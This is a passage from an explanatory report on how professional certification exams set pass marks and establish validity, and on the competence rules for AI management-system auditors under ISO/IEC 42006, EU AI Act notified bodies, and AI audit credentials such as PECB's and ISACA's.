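The 2025 draft requires pass and fail decisions to be valid but doesn't prescribe a way of setting the pass mark. One common method is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent. Each expert then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each exam question correctly.

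Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | **3.40** | **3.50** | **3.15** | **3.35** |

Each judge's total is the score the judge expects from a borderline candidate. The cut score is the average of the three totals, which is 3.35 out of 5, or 67%. Nobody can score exactly 3.35, so the body would probably require four correct answers. Rounding matters much less on a real paper. With 100 questions and the same average percentage, the pass mark would be 67.

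The judges disagree most about question 5. Judge B may think every assessor learns the answer in the first year, while Judge C may know experienced assessors who would get it wrong. Panels often discuss such differences, look at how real candidates performed, and revise their estimates.

The pass mark still depends on how strong a borderline candidate the judges imagine. If they imagined a slightly stronger one and raised every estimate by 0.05, the cut score would rise to 3.60, or 72%. The arithmetic can't show which figure is right, but the method makes the panel's opinion about minimum competence explicit, so that others can examine it. It also takes account of the exam's difficulty, which a fixed percentage does not. The 80% that the Certified Functional Safety Expert programme required could be a low standard on an easy exam and a very high one on a hard exam.

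### How likely is a certificate holder to be competent?

In any examination, some incompetent candidates pass because they guess well or the questions happen to suit them, and some competent ones fail. The chance that a certificate holder is competent depends on how often each error happens and on what share of all candidates were competent.

Suppose 1,000 people take an examination that fails 10% of competent candidates and passes 20% of incompetent ones. If 800 of them are competent, 720 of those pass, along with 40 of the 200 who are not competent. About 95% of the 760 certificate holders are then competent.

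The result is much worse if few of the candidates are competent, even though the examination is exactly the same:

| Competent candidates per 1,000 | Competent people who pass | Incompetent people who pass | Share of holders who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

If *b* is the share of candidates who are competent, *f* the share of competent candidates who fail and *p* the share of incompetent candidates who pass, the share of certificate holders who are competent is *b*(1 − *f*) / [*b*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]. This applies Bayes' theorem in the same way as Goldman's account of second opinions. With *f* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whatever the odds were before.

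New occupations are likely to be near the bottom of the table, because few people have had the chance to become good at the work. Prerequisites can help. If a rule about experience raised the share of candidates who are competent from 20% to 50%, the share of certificate holders who are competent would rise from 53% to 82% without any change to the examination. But the experience would have to be in the right field.

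A higher pass mark also makes certificate holders more likely to be competent, but it fails more competent candidates. Suppose it reduced the share of incompetent candidates who pass from 20% to 5% but increased the share of competent candidates who fail from 10% to 30%. If 200 of every 1,000 candidates were competent, the certification body would certify 140 competent people and 40 incompetent ones, so 78% of holders would be competent instead of 53%. But it would turn away 60 competent people instead of 20. Where one bad assessor could contribute to a fatal accident, this may be justified, provided enough assessors remain to do the work.

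Retakes have the opposite effect. If candidates can try three times and luck on each attempt is independent, an incompetent candidate's chance of passing rises from 20% to about 49%. If 200 of every 1,000 candidates are competent, only about 34% of certificate holders would then be competent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and some candidates learn enough between them to become competent, so the true effect should be smaller. Buyers still have reason to ask how many attempts the certification body allows.

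All these error rates are invented, and a certification body would struggle to measure real ones. To count false passes, it would need another way to find out which candidates are competent. It can more easily estimate consistency, meaning how often the same people would get the same result on another version of the exam. Mehrens, in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, argues that licensing tests need such estimates because their result is pass or fail. But two versions can give almost identical results and both be poor measures of whether someone can do the job. If neither had a question about track layout data, a candidate who knew nothing about the subject could pass both.

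### Content validity and criterion validity

There are two main ways to show that an examination is a good guide to the job. The first is to check its content validity, which means that it represents the work described in the job analysis. Tate (2020), in *Content Validity Evaluation of an Unnamed National Professional Organization Certification Exam*, treats this check as a process with several steps, from the job analysis to the test plan. The second is to measure its criterion validity, which is the extent to which scores predict performance on the real task. A researcher could, for example, compare assessors' scores with the share of hazards they later found.

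ISO/IEC 17024 requires something close to content validity. CEN's text of the 2026 edition defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the scheme intends it to measure. The 2025 draft requires certification bodies to base the examination on the scheme, confirm its content against the job analysis, and recheck its validity at intervals. The draft doesn't require them to show that people with higher scores do the job better, or that people who pass do it better than people who fail.

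Many testing specialists think this is right. Mehrens considers content validity the most appropriate kind of evidence for licensing tests, because these tests are meant to confirm the minimum competence needed to keep clients from harm. Margolis and colleagues write that scores on credentialing examinations are "not designed to predict successful performance on the job". In their view, a credentialing body has to support only the claim that a candidate has reached the minimum standard. An employer who wants to rank applicants needs a different kind of test.

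Criterion validity is also hard to measure. People who fail often never get the job, so researchers can't see how well they would have done it. Safety assessors' mistakes may also stay hidden for years.

However, the minimum standard is only useful if people who fall below it do worse work. Sometimes this is obvious from the content. For example, an assessor who can't read a track plan can't check data against it. It is less obvious that someone who answers 67 questions correctly will notice when a safety case omits a hazard. A reader who relies on the assessor's verdict needs her to notice problems like this, and content validity is only indirect evidence that she will.

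In 1996 a group of African American and Hispanic teachers and teaching candidates challenged New York's certification test in *Gulino*. Members of both groups passed the test at less than 80% of the majority's rate. According to Margolis and colleagues, the court required evidence of a suitable job analysis, competent test development, content related to the job and representative of it, and an appropriate pass mark.

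The court found that the company that developed one version of the test had not started by analyzing teachers' tasks. The company had also tried out the questions on college students instead of working teachers, and had based the pass mark on a small subset of questions without defining minimum competence. The court also noted that no data linked the scores to pupils' performance. Such a link would have been evidence of criterion validity.

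The state then introduced a test of reading and writing. The court's own expert rejected it for almost the same reasons as before, but the court accepted it in 2015. Margolis and colleagues suggest that the judge may have thought it obvious that all teachers need to read and write. If so, the court accepted the test because its link to the job seemed obvious, and that reasoning is little help with a job that outsiders don't understand.

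Evidence that a test is valid for one use also doesn't show that it is valid for another. The California State Personnel Board quotes a rule from the American testing profession's standards that anyone who uses a test in a way nobody has validated must justify the new use. A railway that accepted the interlocking certificate from somebody applying to assess brakes would therefore need its own evidence that the examination is relevant to brakes. Answering Walton's field question would require the same evidence.

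### What different examinations can measure

The standard allows written, oral, practical and observational examinations. Three common formats have different strengths:

| Format | What it can measure | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice paper | Knowledge across a wide field, and short judgments with one best answer | The options give hints, and candidates never have to notice a problem unprompted |
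| Practical examination | Performance on a realistic task, such as finding planted faults in a safety case | There is time for only a few tasks, and they are expensive to prepare |
| Observed work | Performance in the real job, including interviewing and resisting pressure | Cases differ between candidates, and the observer may not know the right answer |

A multiple-choice paper is cheap to mark, gives every candidate the same questions, and has enough of them to produce a fairly precise score. If a candidate answers 80 out of 100 correctly, and the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the 95% confidence interval for her success rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If she finds four out of five planted faults in a practical examination, the interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The practical examination is much closer to the job, but a single sitting gives only a very rough estimate of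 how good she is at it.

Many American bar examinations, which lawyers must pass to practise, combine written papers with a practical task. Candidates use a supplied set of documents to complete a piece of legal work. Because the documents contain what they need, the task tests professional skill without requiring knowledge of a particular area of law. This suits law, where a national survey found more than 25 practice areas. An examiner of safety assessors could do something similar with a short safety case for an unfamiliar machine. Passing would show that a candidate can follow an argument and find its gaps, but she would need a separate test of whether she knows how interlockings fail.

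A tight time limit could also make an examination reward quick readers over careful ones, which would be a flaw unless the job analysis had shown that speed is important. In a dispute over extra time in West Virginia's bar examination, a member of the licensing board testified that lawyers need to be able to work under time constraints, and the court found the board's position more credible than the candidate's. A safety assessor, however, may have weeks to read a safety case.

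Observing candidates at work avoids this artificiality. An experienced assessor can watch a candidate interview engineers, decide which documents to open and explain an unwelcome conclusion to a project manager. But the observer has no answer key, so if both of them overlook the same hazard, the candidate can still get a good report. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is watching, so a good report doesn't show that the candidate will be as careful when working alone.

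### Stable jobs and agreed answers

All of these methods work best when the job is well described and changes slowly. A job analysis needs enough people who already do the work in similar ways for their answers to form one description. If five companies each use the title "assessor" for a different job, the average of their assessors' answers may describe none of those jobs. The Angoff method also needs enough practitioners, because judges who have met only a few can hardly picture a borderline candidate.

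Even established professions have to replace parts of their examinations. The body behind the American architects' examination used to set design tasks in simplified software. Margolis and colleagues report that it dropped these tasks because other people in architects' offices had taken over the activities and the software no longer resembled what architects used. The new examination depends less on any particular technology, which was possible because the knowledge and reasoning behind the tasks had outlasted the software.

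When the knowledge a job requires is changing, the certification body has to repeat the job analysis and write new questions before recertification can be of much use. Otherwise, holders who recertify every three years show only that they still know outdated material.

Examiners also need agreed right answers. If two respected assessors disagree about whether the evidence in a safety case is sufficient, and the certification body marks one verdict as correct, the examination partly measures whether candidates agree with the people who wrote it. Goldman makes this point about credentials in general.

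A certification body could drop every disputed question, but the exam would then cover only the settled parts of the job, and buyers may most need an expert in disputed cases. It could instead mark the reasoning, giving credit to candidates who identify the important gaps whatever verdict they reach, but the examiners would then have to agree on which gaps are important. The body could also plant the faults itself, as ABB does in its course for assessors, so that at least some answers are certain. This works only for kinds of fault that somebody already knows how to recognise.

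The introduction to the standard gives a more hopeful view of rapid change, describing certification as a response to faster innovation and growing specialisation because a common scheme can make up for differences in people's education and training. That is plausible when experts know what the new work requires but schools don't yet teach it. The introduction also says that other forms of qualification are sometimes more appropriate, but it doesn't explain how to tell when an occupation is too new to certify.

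## What must auditors know under conformity assessment rules for AI?

AI auditing is a new occupation, but ISO and the IEC have published rules for it. Under these rules, the main duty falls on the auditor's employer, the certification body, which must decide which of its people are competent to audit an AI developer. An accreditation body checks how well it makes these decisions.

### Who checks the auditor

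The company in the earlier example, which makes an AI system for reading chest X-rays, might want its AI management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001. It would hire a certification body, which sends auditors and must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the certification body and must itself follow ISO/IEC 17011.

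Accreditation bodies evaluate one another so that buyers in one country can rely on certificates from another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for certification until the IAF closed on 1 January 2026. Its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), whose *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) says that recognition of existing accredited results continues without interruption.

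An accreditation body reads the certification body's files and visits its offices. It also sends assessors to watch real audits, a practice called witnessing. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) set out the procedure. The assessors normally watch the whole audit and may ask for any document the auditors have read. They may not question the client or offer opinions during the audit. Afterwards they report on the auditors' competence and technique, and on any significant problem the auditors missed or failed to report.

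A client that refuses a witnessed audit without an accepted reason can lose its accredited certificate, and it may not move to another certification body to avoid one.

Witnessing shows how auditors behave, but as with other observed work, there is no known set of correct findings to compare theirs against. It also covers only a sample of audits. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) requires office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. If a certification body had 40 auditors and its accreditation body watched two new pairs each year, it would take ten years to see them all. An accreditation symbol on a certificate therefore doesn't show that an accreditation assessor ever watched the auditors concerned. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body itself to have a competent evaluator observe each new auditor conducting an audit, and to repeat such observations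 periodically.

### Competence by function

ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides certification into functions and requires the certification body to define the knowledge and skills needed for each. Someone reviews the client's application, determines what competence the audit needs and selects the team. The auditors then carry out the audit. Someone who took no part in it reviews the result and decides whether to grant the certificate.

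Under the standard, the team as a whole must have the "totality of the competences", so no single auditor has to know everything. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces this requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist it uses to examine those bodies' paperwork.

If the auditors lack some specialist knowledge, the certification body can add a technical expert. For the X-ray company, this might be a researcher who has built medical image classifiers. She can advise the auditors but can't act as an auditor herself, and an auditor must accompany her. This lets a certification body use people who know a great deal about AI and nothing about auditing. The auditors still decide whether to record a problem as a failure, even when the expert understands it best, so they have to understand her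 advice well enough to act on it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general standard covers fields from quality management to energy use, so ISO and the IEC wrote a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). The product page for the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), explains that the standard gives specific competence criteria because AI certification is a new market. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification.

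The supplement distinguishes between what every auditor must know and what the team must know between them:

| Subject | Person who selects the team | Auditors | Person who reviews the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification rules | Required | Each of them | Required |
| Basic AI concepts and the life cycle of an AI system | Required | Each of them | Required |
| Terms, technologies and risks in the client's sector | Required | Each of them | Required |
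| Legal obligations that apply to AI | Required | The team | Required |
| AI risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias | Not required | Between them | Required |
| Machine learning and other AI techniques | Not required | Between them | Required |

The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the X-ray system missed tumours in one group of patients, the auditors should be able to work out whether to look at data collection, testing or complaint handling.

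The person who selects the audit team has a difficult job but the lightest competence requirements. She must decide what technical knowledge the audit needs, even though she isn't required to know about machine learning. The railway in the interlocking example had the same problem. A selector who thinks of AI as one subject might send a specialist in language models to audit a company that classifies images.

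The supplement partly guards against this. The certification body must define criteria for each "technical area", which can be a kind of AI, such as computer vision, an application, such as healthcare, or both. But the body also decides how deep auditors' knowledge must be. Two accredited bodies could therefore set quite different standards for the same audit and both comply, provided their accreditation bodies accept those standards.

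The rules on experience are more exact. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, under supervision within the last five years
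- continuing professional development

The same criteria apply to people who review audit reports. The person who formally decides on the certificate can have more general knowledge if a different employee has reviewed the report.

One year of experience is a low minimum, and the supplement doesn't specify what the work must involve. A data protection officer who spent that year writing rules for staff use of chatbots could arguably meet the experience requirement, though she would still need to know about AI concepts and the client's sector.

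Team leaders must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits. They also need experience of audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three under ISO/IEC 42001. Almost nobody had conducted three at the start, so for up to two years after the year of publication, which would run to the end of 2027, the supervisor's three audits can be of information security management instead. Goldman traced a credential's value to the track record of whoever vouched for its holder, and for some team leaders in late 2026 that record is in information security.

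Technical experts don't have to meet any of these minimums. The certification body chooses them case by case, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds nothing to the general rules for external experts, which cover matters such as confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is sensible because the best person in this field may be a young researcher who has never worked in an IT department. However, the team member who knows the most about AI may be the one for whom the standards set the fewest requirements.

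The certification body must keep up-to-date records of its personnel's qualifications, training, experience, affiliations and competence. For each auditor, it must show evidence of a recognised qualification in AI management systems, which is one reason people buy lead auditor certificates. The evidence must also include professional development and, where applicable, training courses, registration as an auditor and AI audits observed by another authorised auditor.

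Other rules protect independence. The certification body may not give its ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It can hire individual auditors on contract but can't outsource the audit to another organisation.

### How long an audit lasts

Competent auditors also need enough time. ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit times according to how many people work on AI at the client and what the client does with it. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a firm that carries out these audits, gives the figures for organisations of up to 175 people. These are some of them, in auditor days:

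| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer is responsible for the full life cycle of a product that uses AI. The certification body starts from headcount, counting part-time staff and contractors as fractions of a full-time person, and must also take account of complexity and risk. Starting from headcount suits management systems, because more people usually means more procedures to check, but it suits frontier AI less well, since a small company can build a very capable model.

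ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit-time figures as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site, whereas ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes experts' time. A client who wants to know how much auditing it will get should ask whether the certification body's total includes experts' time.

After the first audit, the certification body returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year and normally does a full recertification audit in the third year. A model developer may replace its main product several times in that period. The developer must report major changes to its management system, but a new model developed under the same procedures might not count as such a change.

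### How many bodies are accredited

At least ten certification bodies held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by late 2026. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven bodies in its pilot were close to completion and 12 more were working on their applications. Its assessors were then witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS gave its first accreditation for the standard to BSI. UKAS has since finished the pilot and still accepts applications, according to its *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*.

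By March 2026, BSI (2026) also held accreditation from ANAB and from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. Schellman (2024), an American certification body, lists accreditation from ANAB and UKAS on a page updated in June 2026. UKAS has also accredited LRQA and NQA, and it reissued NQA's schedule on 30 October (UKAS, 2026). It has accredited ISOQAR as well, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). ANAB has accredited DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and DEKRA. Italy's Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

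The tenth is A Good Certification Group. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) described it in September as one of four bodies accredited by the joint system of Australia and New Zealand. Some of the other three may be among the nine above, so there are at least ten.

Accreditation doesn't necessarily show what kind of AI a certification body knows about. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not divide this programme into sectors, so a body with experience only in fraud detection can hold the same accreditation as one that specialises in medical imaging. Anyone relying on an audit therefore has to put Walton's field question to the team that carried it out.

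### What an auditor checks in dangerous-capability testing

According to Schellman, the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists controls. The auditors first read the documents to see whether the system is properly designed and the client is ready. In a second stage, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

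A hypothetical AI developer has 150 people working on AI. It builds models and sells products based on them. Before each release, its staff test whether the new model could help somebody make a biological weapon by asking it 200 questions, and two biologists mark the answers. If the model gets more than 60% right, a committee has to approve the release. The latest model scored 35%, so the company released it.

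By the figures above, the certification body would schedule 17.5 auditor days, or just under nine days each for two auditors. They must cover the whole management system in that time, so they may have a day or two for these tests.

| Subject | What the auditors would check | What they would normally leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It covers this kind of misuse and leads to a control, such as the test | Whether the company has estimated the danger correctly |
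| Test procedure | The right people approved it and staff followed it | Whether the 200 questions resemble the real task |
| Testers | Records show that they meet the company's own competence criteria | How good they are at getting the most out of a model |
| Result | Staff recorded the 35% and reported it to the right manager | Whether the model would score 70% with a search tool or better prompts |
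| Release | The company followed its 60% rule | Whether a model that scores 59% is safe to release |

The company could pass on every point in the middle column and still have released a dangerous model. An AI evaluator would run new tests to investigate the points in the right-hand column. The auditors have to use interviews, observation and documents, and may use other methods too, but nothing requires them to run the model.

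The boundary between the columns isn't fixed. NABCB's checklist requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and to make sure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. Good auditors might notice that the company sells the model with a search tool but tests it without one, and conclude that the test can't control the risk. They could then record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), but they would have to tie it to a specific requirement of the standard and couldn't recommend a better test.

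Auditors are much less likely to notice this if none of them has ever tested a model for dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42006 requires knowledge of machine learning, risk management and bias, but it mentions neither biology nor attempts to bring out a model's hidden abilities. The certification body could include these subjects in its criteria for the technical area. Whether it does depends on the person who reviews the application, who may not know these subjects matter.

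The company may also refuse to show auditors its questions because they could help a terrorist. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on safe access. If the auditors come across evidence of an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body.

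Certification bodies' advertising can obscure these limits. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* offers "end-to-end lifecycle assurance", but explains that the audits evaluate controls, from the first idea to monitoring after release. The certificate itself must state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services, and it must identify the version of the document that defines its scope. Readers can check that document to see whether the certificate covers the model in question.

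### When the EU AI Act requires a notified body

Product rules instead concern whether a particular system meets the law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Most of these systems never go to an outside assessor.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
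| Biometric systems where such standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| Systems in the Act's seven other listed areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product |

Harmonised standards are European standards, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply once the EU has published a reference to them. A market surveillance authority, rather than a notified body, assesses a biometric system that needs outside assessment if the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use it.

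A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess for itself whether the software meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease, for example from X-rays, generally needs assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. General-purpose models come under separate rules, which don't involve notified bodies.

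A notified body can examine a system much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to. It reviews the technical documentation and, where relevant, the data used for training and testing. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all of this is still not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. Its reviewers therefore need to be able to design tests as well as read test reports.

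Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and to work with professional integrity and the "requisite competence in the specific field". They must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements. They may use outside experts, but must have enough competence of their own to judge the experts' work.

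The article does not specify a degree or a number of years of experience. A body that wants to become a notified body applies to a national authority, which judges whether its staff meet these general terms. The applicant can support its case with an accreditation certificate. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application includes a certificate and two months if it does not.

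The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the duties they support start later. The 2026 amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives notified bodies more time to find staff and standards committees more time to write the standards those staff will apply.

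### The price of exact requirements

The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, is much more specific. Its Annex VII lays down what different people in a notified body must have done:

| Role | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Product reviewer | A relevant degree or equivalent; four years' work with healthcare products or in related activities, including two in the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology, or on the scientific questions under assessment |
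| Site auditor | A relevant degree or equivalent; four years' work with healthcare products or in related activities, including two in quality management |
| Final reviewers and decision-makers | Employment by the notified body itself; knowledge and comprehensive experience of the law, devices and assessment procedures as a group |

Product reviewers and site auditors also need to know the law, the relevant standards and risk management. In exceptional cases, a notified body can use someone who doesn't fully meet the criteria, but it must justify this to the authority that supervises it.

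These rules come closer to addressing Walton's field question than anything in ISO/IEC 42006 or the AI Act. John Smith, the software designer in the British guidance, could describe his work for a car plant as four years in information technology, but not as two years with infusion pumps. An outsider can also check years and job titles more easily than "requisite competence".

Exact requirements also exclude people. A reviewer needs two years of relevant technical or scientific work, and manufacturers want to hire the same specialists. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices to get new certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, because the notified bodies didn't have enough capacity. These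 figures don't show how much of the backlog came from the staff requirements, since the bodies also had to go through a slow designation process and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files.

The same approach would be harder to apply to AI. Two years' experience with a type of pump is still useful when a new version comes out, but a reviewer who spent two years testing image classifiers may know little about a product built on a general-purpose model released six months ago. Almost nobody would qualify if the rule defined the technology narrowly, while defining it as "AI" would let in nearly everybody in the industry, and the requirement would no longer distinguish between fields.

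The X-ray company will deal with both kinds of rule at once. Its reviewer must have four years' experience in or around healthcare products, including two years of the kinds of work specified in the regulation. The notified body and the authority that designates it decide how much she or her colleagues must know about AI.

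## What do the AI audit and governance certificates test?

A certification body that audits AI developers under ISO/IEC 42006 must show that each of its auditors has a recognised qualification in AI management systems. Several organisations sell such qualifications, along with other certificates for people who audit or govern AI. These credentials have similar titles but very different requirements.

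ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), and its candidate guide describes the exam (ISACA, 2025). The company PECB certifies people in the use of many ISO standards. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, last revised in July 2026, contains the rules and syllabus for its lead auditor certificate.

BSI and DEKRA certify companies and also train auditors. BSI (2025) offers courses on the standard and on auditing, and people who have applied their training at work can gain "certified" status. DEKRA's *ISO 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Training* lasts four days and costs $2,095. Britain's Chartered Quality Institute runs a register of auditors, IRCA, with grades that depend on training and experience.

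| Credential | What candidates need beforehand | How the issuer assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | Another credential in auditing or accounting | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours |
| PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Five years' work, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit activities | 80 multiple-choice questions in 3 hours, with a pass mark of 70% |
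| BSI, Certified Lead Auditor Professional | BSI's own professional qualification or an equivalent, and three full audits in the last three years | A review of the candidate's record |
| DEKRA, lead auditor course | An interest in the subject and a copy of the standard | An exam for each of three units |
| IRCA, Associate Auditor | No audit experience | A pass in an approved auditor course, or an equivalent |

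*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) names several more. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors through their own programmes, and the International Association for Algorithm Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has a certificate in AI governance, mainly for people who manage AI inside a company rather than audit it from outside.

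"Certified" means different things across this market. BSI says its certified status is "not a qualification or assessment in itself" but recognition that a qualified auditor has used the training in practice. BSI counts the audits a person has done, even if they missed serious problems. At IRCA, an Associate Auditor may never have audited anything, while an Internal Auditor needs at least five internal audits. A client who sees only the logo on a CV can't tell which of these requirements the person has met.

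### An auditing exam with some AI in it

PECB publishes the most detailed syllabus. It divides the 80 questions among seven subjects:

| Subject | Questions | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and concepts of AI and its management | 12 | 15% |
| Requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | 8 | 10% |
| Audit concepts and principles | 16 | 20% |
| Preparing an audit | 9 | 11.25% |
| Conducting an audit | 19 | 23.75% |
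| Closing an audit | 7 | 8.75% |
| Managing an audit programme | 9 | 11.25% |

Three quarters of the exam is about auditing, and most of that would be much the same for a standard on energy use. Only the 12 questions in the first row are about AI itself, and some of those concern ISO standards and the role of certification bodies. A candidate needs 56 correct answers to pass, with no minimum for each subject, so someone who got all 12 of those questions wrong could still pass by answering 56 of the other 68 (82%) correctly.

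Under the syllabus, candidates should be able to distinguish machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, and to interpret the stages in the life of an AI system. The syllabus also covers "soft computing", an older umbrella term for methods such as fuzzy logic. It does not mention language models. According to the revision history, PECB has updated links, wording, a flowchart and the rules on maintaining a certificate since the first release in December 2024, but has not changed the subjects. The scheme came out seven months before ISO/IEC 42006.

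This exam and PECB's separate exam for people who set up AI management systems both have a pass mark of 70%. PECB is more likely to have chosen a fixed percentage than to have used the Angoff method, which would give exactly 70% for both exams only by coincidence.

The experience requirement is more demanding. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have four years' work experience, one of them related to AI, whereas PECB requires five years, two of them related to AI. The 300 hours of audit activities come to about 37 working days, though they can include planning and drafting reports. PECB checks the candidate's application and CV and asks for two referees, but doesn't watch the candidate at work.

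It is also unclear what kind of audits count toward the 300 hours. The scheme lists them under management system audits in general, while PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*, the page behind the certificate's digital badge, requires 300 hours of auditing AI management systems. Under the looser reading, an auditor of factory quality systems might have enough hours without having audited an AI company.

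A PECB certificate lasts three years. To renew it, a lead auditor reports 90 hours of professional activity and pays the fees, without taking another exam. The hours can come from audits, training, seminars or private study. An auditor who attends the same introductory seminar each year will renew on the same terms as one who reads about new models every week.

### An AI exam for people who already audit

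AAIA candidates, by contrast, have already qualified as auditors or accountants, so ISACA gives only 21% of the exam to audit tools and techniques. Another 33% covers governance and risk. The remaining 46%, about 41 questions, covers how organisations build, change, test and monitor AI systems, compared with 12 questions on AI of any kind in PECB's exam.

This design is sensible if the earlier credential covers what the AAIA does not. ISACA launched the AAIA for holders of its own certificate for information systems auditors, the Institute of Internal Auditors' certificate, or the American licence for certified public accountants (CPAs), and added six more credentials in July 2025. An information systems auditor has probably examined software controls for years, but a CPA may have spent a whole career on company accounts. ISACA's brochure also lists experience of IT audit or advisory work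 and "some technical experience with AI systems". Both help, but "some" sets no clear minimum.

In the same brochure, ISACA tells auditors that passing the exam and earning the certificate shows they can audit AI systems, including large language models. This kind of exam can't show that much, and Generowicz made the same objection to the functional safety exams. Candidates have 100 seconds per question, which is enough to show that they know what a test of a language model is for, but not that they could find the flaw in a real test report.

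### Frontier models in the syllabuses

Judging the risk of a frontier model involves at least four subjects that an ordinary software audit does not:

- dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help somebody do serious harm
- elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, with better prompts, tools or further training
- safeguard testing, which checks whether users can get around a model's refusals and filters
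- safety cases, and how to tell whether the evidence in one supports its conclusion

As of late 2026, PECB's lead auditor syllabus contains none of these. For the AAIA, Digicomp, a Swiss training company, publishes a fuller list of topics than the summary in ISACA's guide, and the topics it lists under AI operations and audit techniques don't include them by name either. The closest matches are these:

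| Subject | Closest match in PECB's syllabus | Closest match in the AAIA topics |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Stages of the AI system life cycle | Testing methods for AI solutions |
| Elicitation | None | Testing methods for AI solutions |
| Safeguard testing | "Technical verification", as one way to collect evidence | Threats and vulnerabilities related to AI |
| Safety cases | Ways to corroborate and evaluate audit evidence | Techniques for collecting audit evidence |

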